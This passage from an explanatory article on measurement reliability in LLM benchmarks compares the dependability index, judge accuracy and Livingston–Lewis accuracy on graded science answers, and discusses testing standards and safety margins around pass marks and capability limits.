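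### Why is the dependability index not the chance of a correct decision?

The dependability index also concerns a pass mark, but it measures squared distances instead of counting decisions:

index = average of (true score − pass mark)² / average of (observed score − pass mark)²

Suppose every model in a group has a true score 10 points above the pass mark, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The index is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.80, but each model has a 98% chance of passing. If the true scores are only 5 points above the pass mark, the index is 0.50 and the chance of passing is 84%.

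*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* compares the index with the accuracy of a judge's decisions. The test-takers are again the 180 science answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 graded, and an answer passes if it contains enough of the ten claims.

| Claims needed to pass | Judge's accuracy | Index for the judge's verdicts | Index for error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 |
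| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 |

The index is lowest when the pass mark is close to the average score. Correct totals averaged 5.5 claims and the judge's totals averaged about half a claim more, so the judge's index is lowest at a pass mark of 6.

Error-free grading has an index well below 1 for two reasons. The index treats the ten claims as a sample from a wider set, so it counts chance differences in which claims are chosen as error. It also uses squared distances. Zhu's results for a third measure, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, help separate these effects because it counts correct decisions, as ordinary accuracy does, but treats the claims as a sample. With five claims needed to pass, error-free grading has an accuracy of 1 on these claims, a Livingston–Lewis accuracy of 0.78 and an index of 0.54. The drop from 1 to 0.78 comes from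 allowing the claims to change, and the drop from 0.78 to 0.54 comes from using squared distances instead of counting decisions.

Ordinary accuracy measures whether the judge applied this checklist correctly. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is better for predicting whether the same answers would pass with a different sample of claims. The index squares distances from the pass mark, which gives large distances more weight, so it is useful if a mistake about a test-taker far from the mark is much worse than one about a borderline case.

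The judge's accuracy also has limits as evidence. With five claims needed to pass, its accuracy is 0.928 (95% interval 0.893 to 0.962), but this excludes 30 answers for which the judge's output was unusable. Treating those outputs as failing grades lowers the accuracy to 0.852, and counting them all as errors lowers it to 0.795. The judge almost never missed a claim that was present, so nearly all its errors on the other 180 answers must have been undeserved passes.

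### What do psychometric standards ask for?

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* set no minimum reliability for decisions about individuals. The 2014 edition recommends more precision when a decision has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, and allows less when other evidence will support the decision or a mistake is easy to correct. It also recommends that test developers report the standard error near each pass mark, estimate the percentage of test-takers who would get the same result if tested twice, and state which sources of error their figures include.

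These recommendations concern tests of people. In the survey reported in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025), members of one of the three associations suggested that the next edition address AI and machine learning. Much of the current advice already fits a benchmark with a pass mark, including the advice to report the standard error near the pass mark. This should be the absolute standard error, because drawing easy questions can help a model pass. Lee and Harris accordingly prefer reliability coefficients based on absolute error for pass-or-fail decisions.

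Evaluators can also estimate q directly, without a group of other models, by testing the model repeatedly with new questions, prompts and judges each time. The share of tests that the model passes is roughly q.

### Adding a safety margin

With a bare pass mark, a model passes if it scores at least 80%. With a safety margin, it passes only if a model whose true score was exactly 80% would be unlikely to score that high. To keep that chance to 5%, the rule requires a score of at least 85% on 200 questions or 82.2% on 1,000. The table gives the chance of passing under each rule, ignoring shared errors and clusters.

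| True score | Bare pass mark, 200 questions | With margin, 200 questions | With margin, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 18% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| 83% | 89% | 26% | 76% |
| 86% | 99% | 70% | over 99% |

The margin prevents most undeserved passes, but on the short test it also fails three quarters of the models with a true score of 83%. Whether to use one depends on which mistake is worse. A pass mark without a margin may be good enough for choosing models to examine further, while a margin makes more sense if a wrong pass could cause serious harm. The margin also gives developers a reason to run longer tests, because adding questions lowers the score a model needs to pass.

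If a model must stay below a capability limit, for instance on a dangerous task, the margin for error belongs below that limit. Suppose the limit is a 20% success rate and the model succeeds on 8 of 50 tasks, or 16%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would succeed on 8 or fewer tasks 31% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model is below the limit. To keep the risk of wrongly clearing such a model under 5%, the evaluator could allow at most 5 successes in 50.
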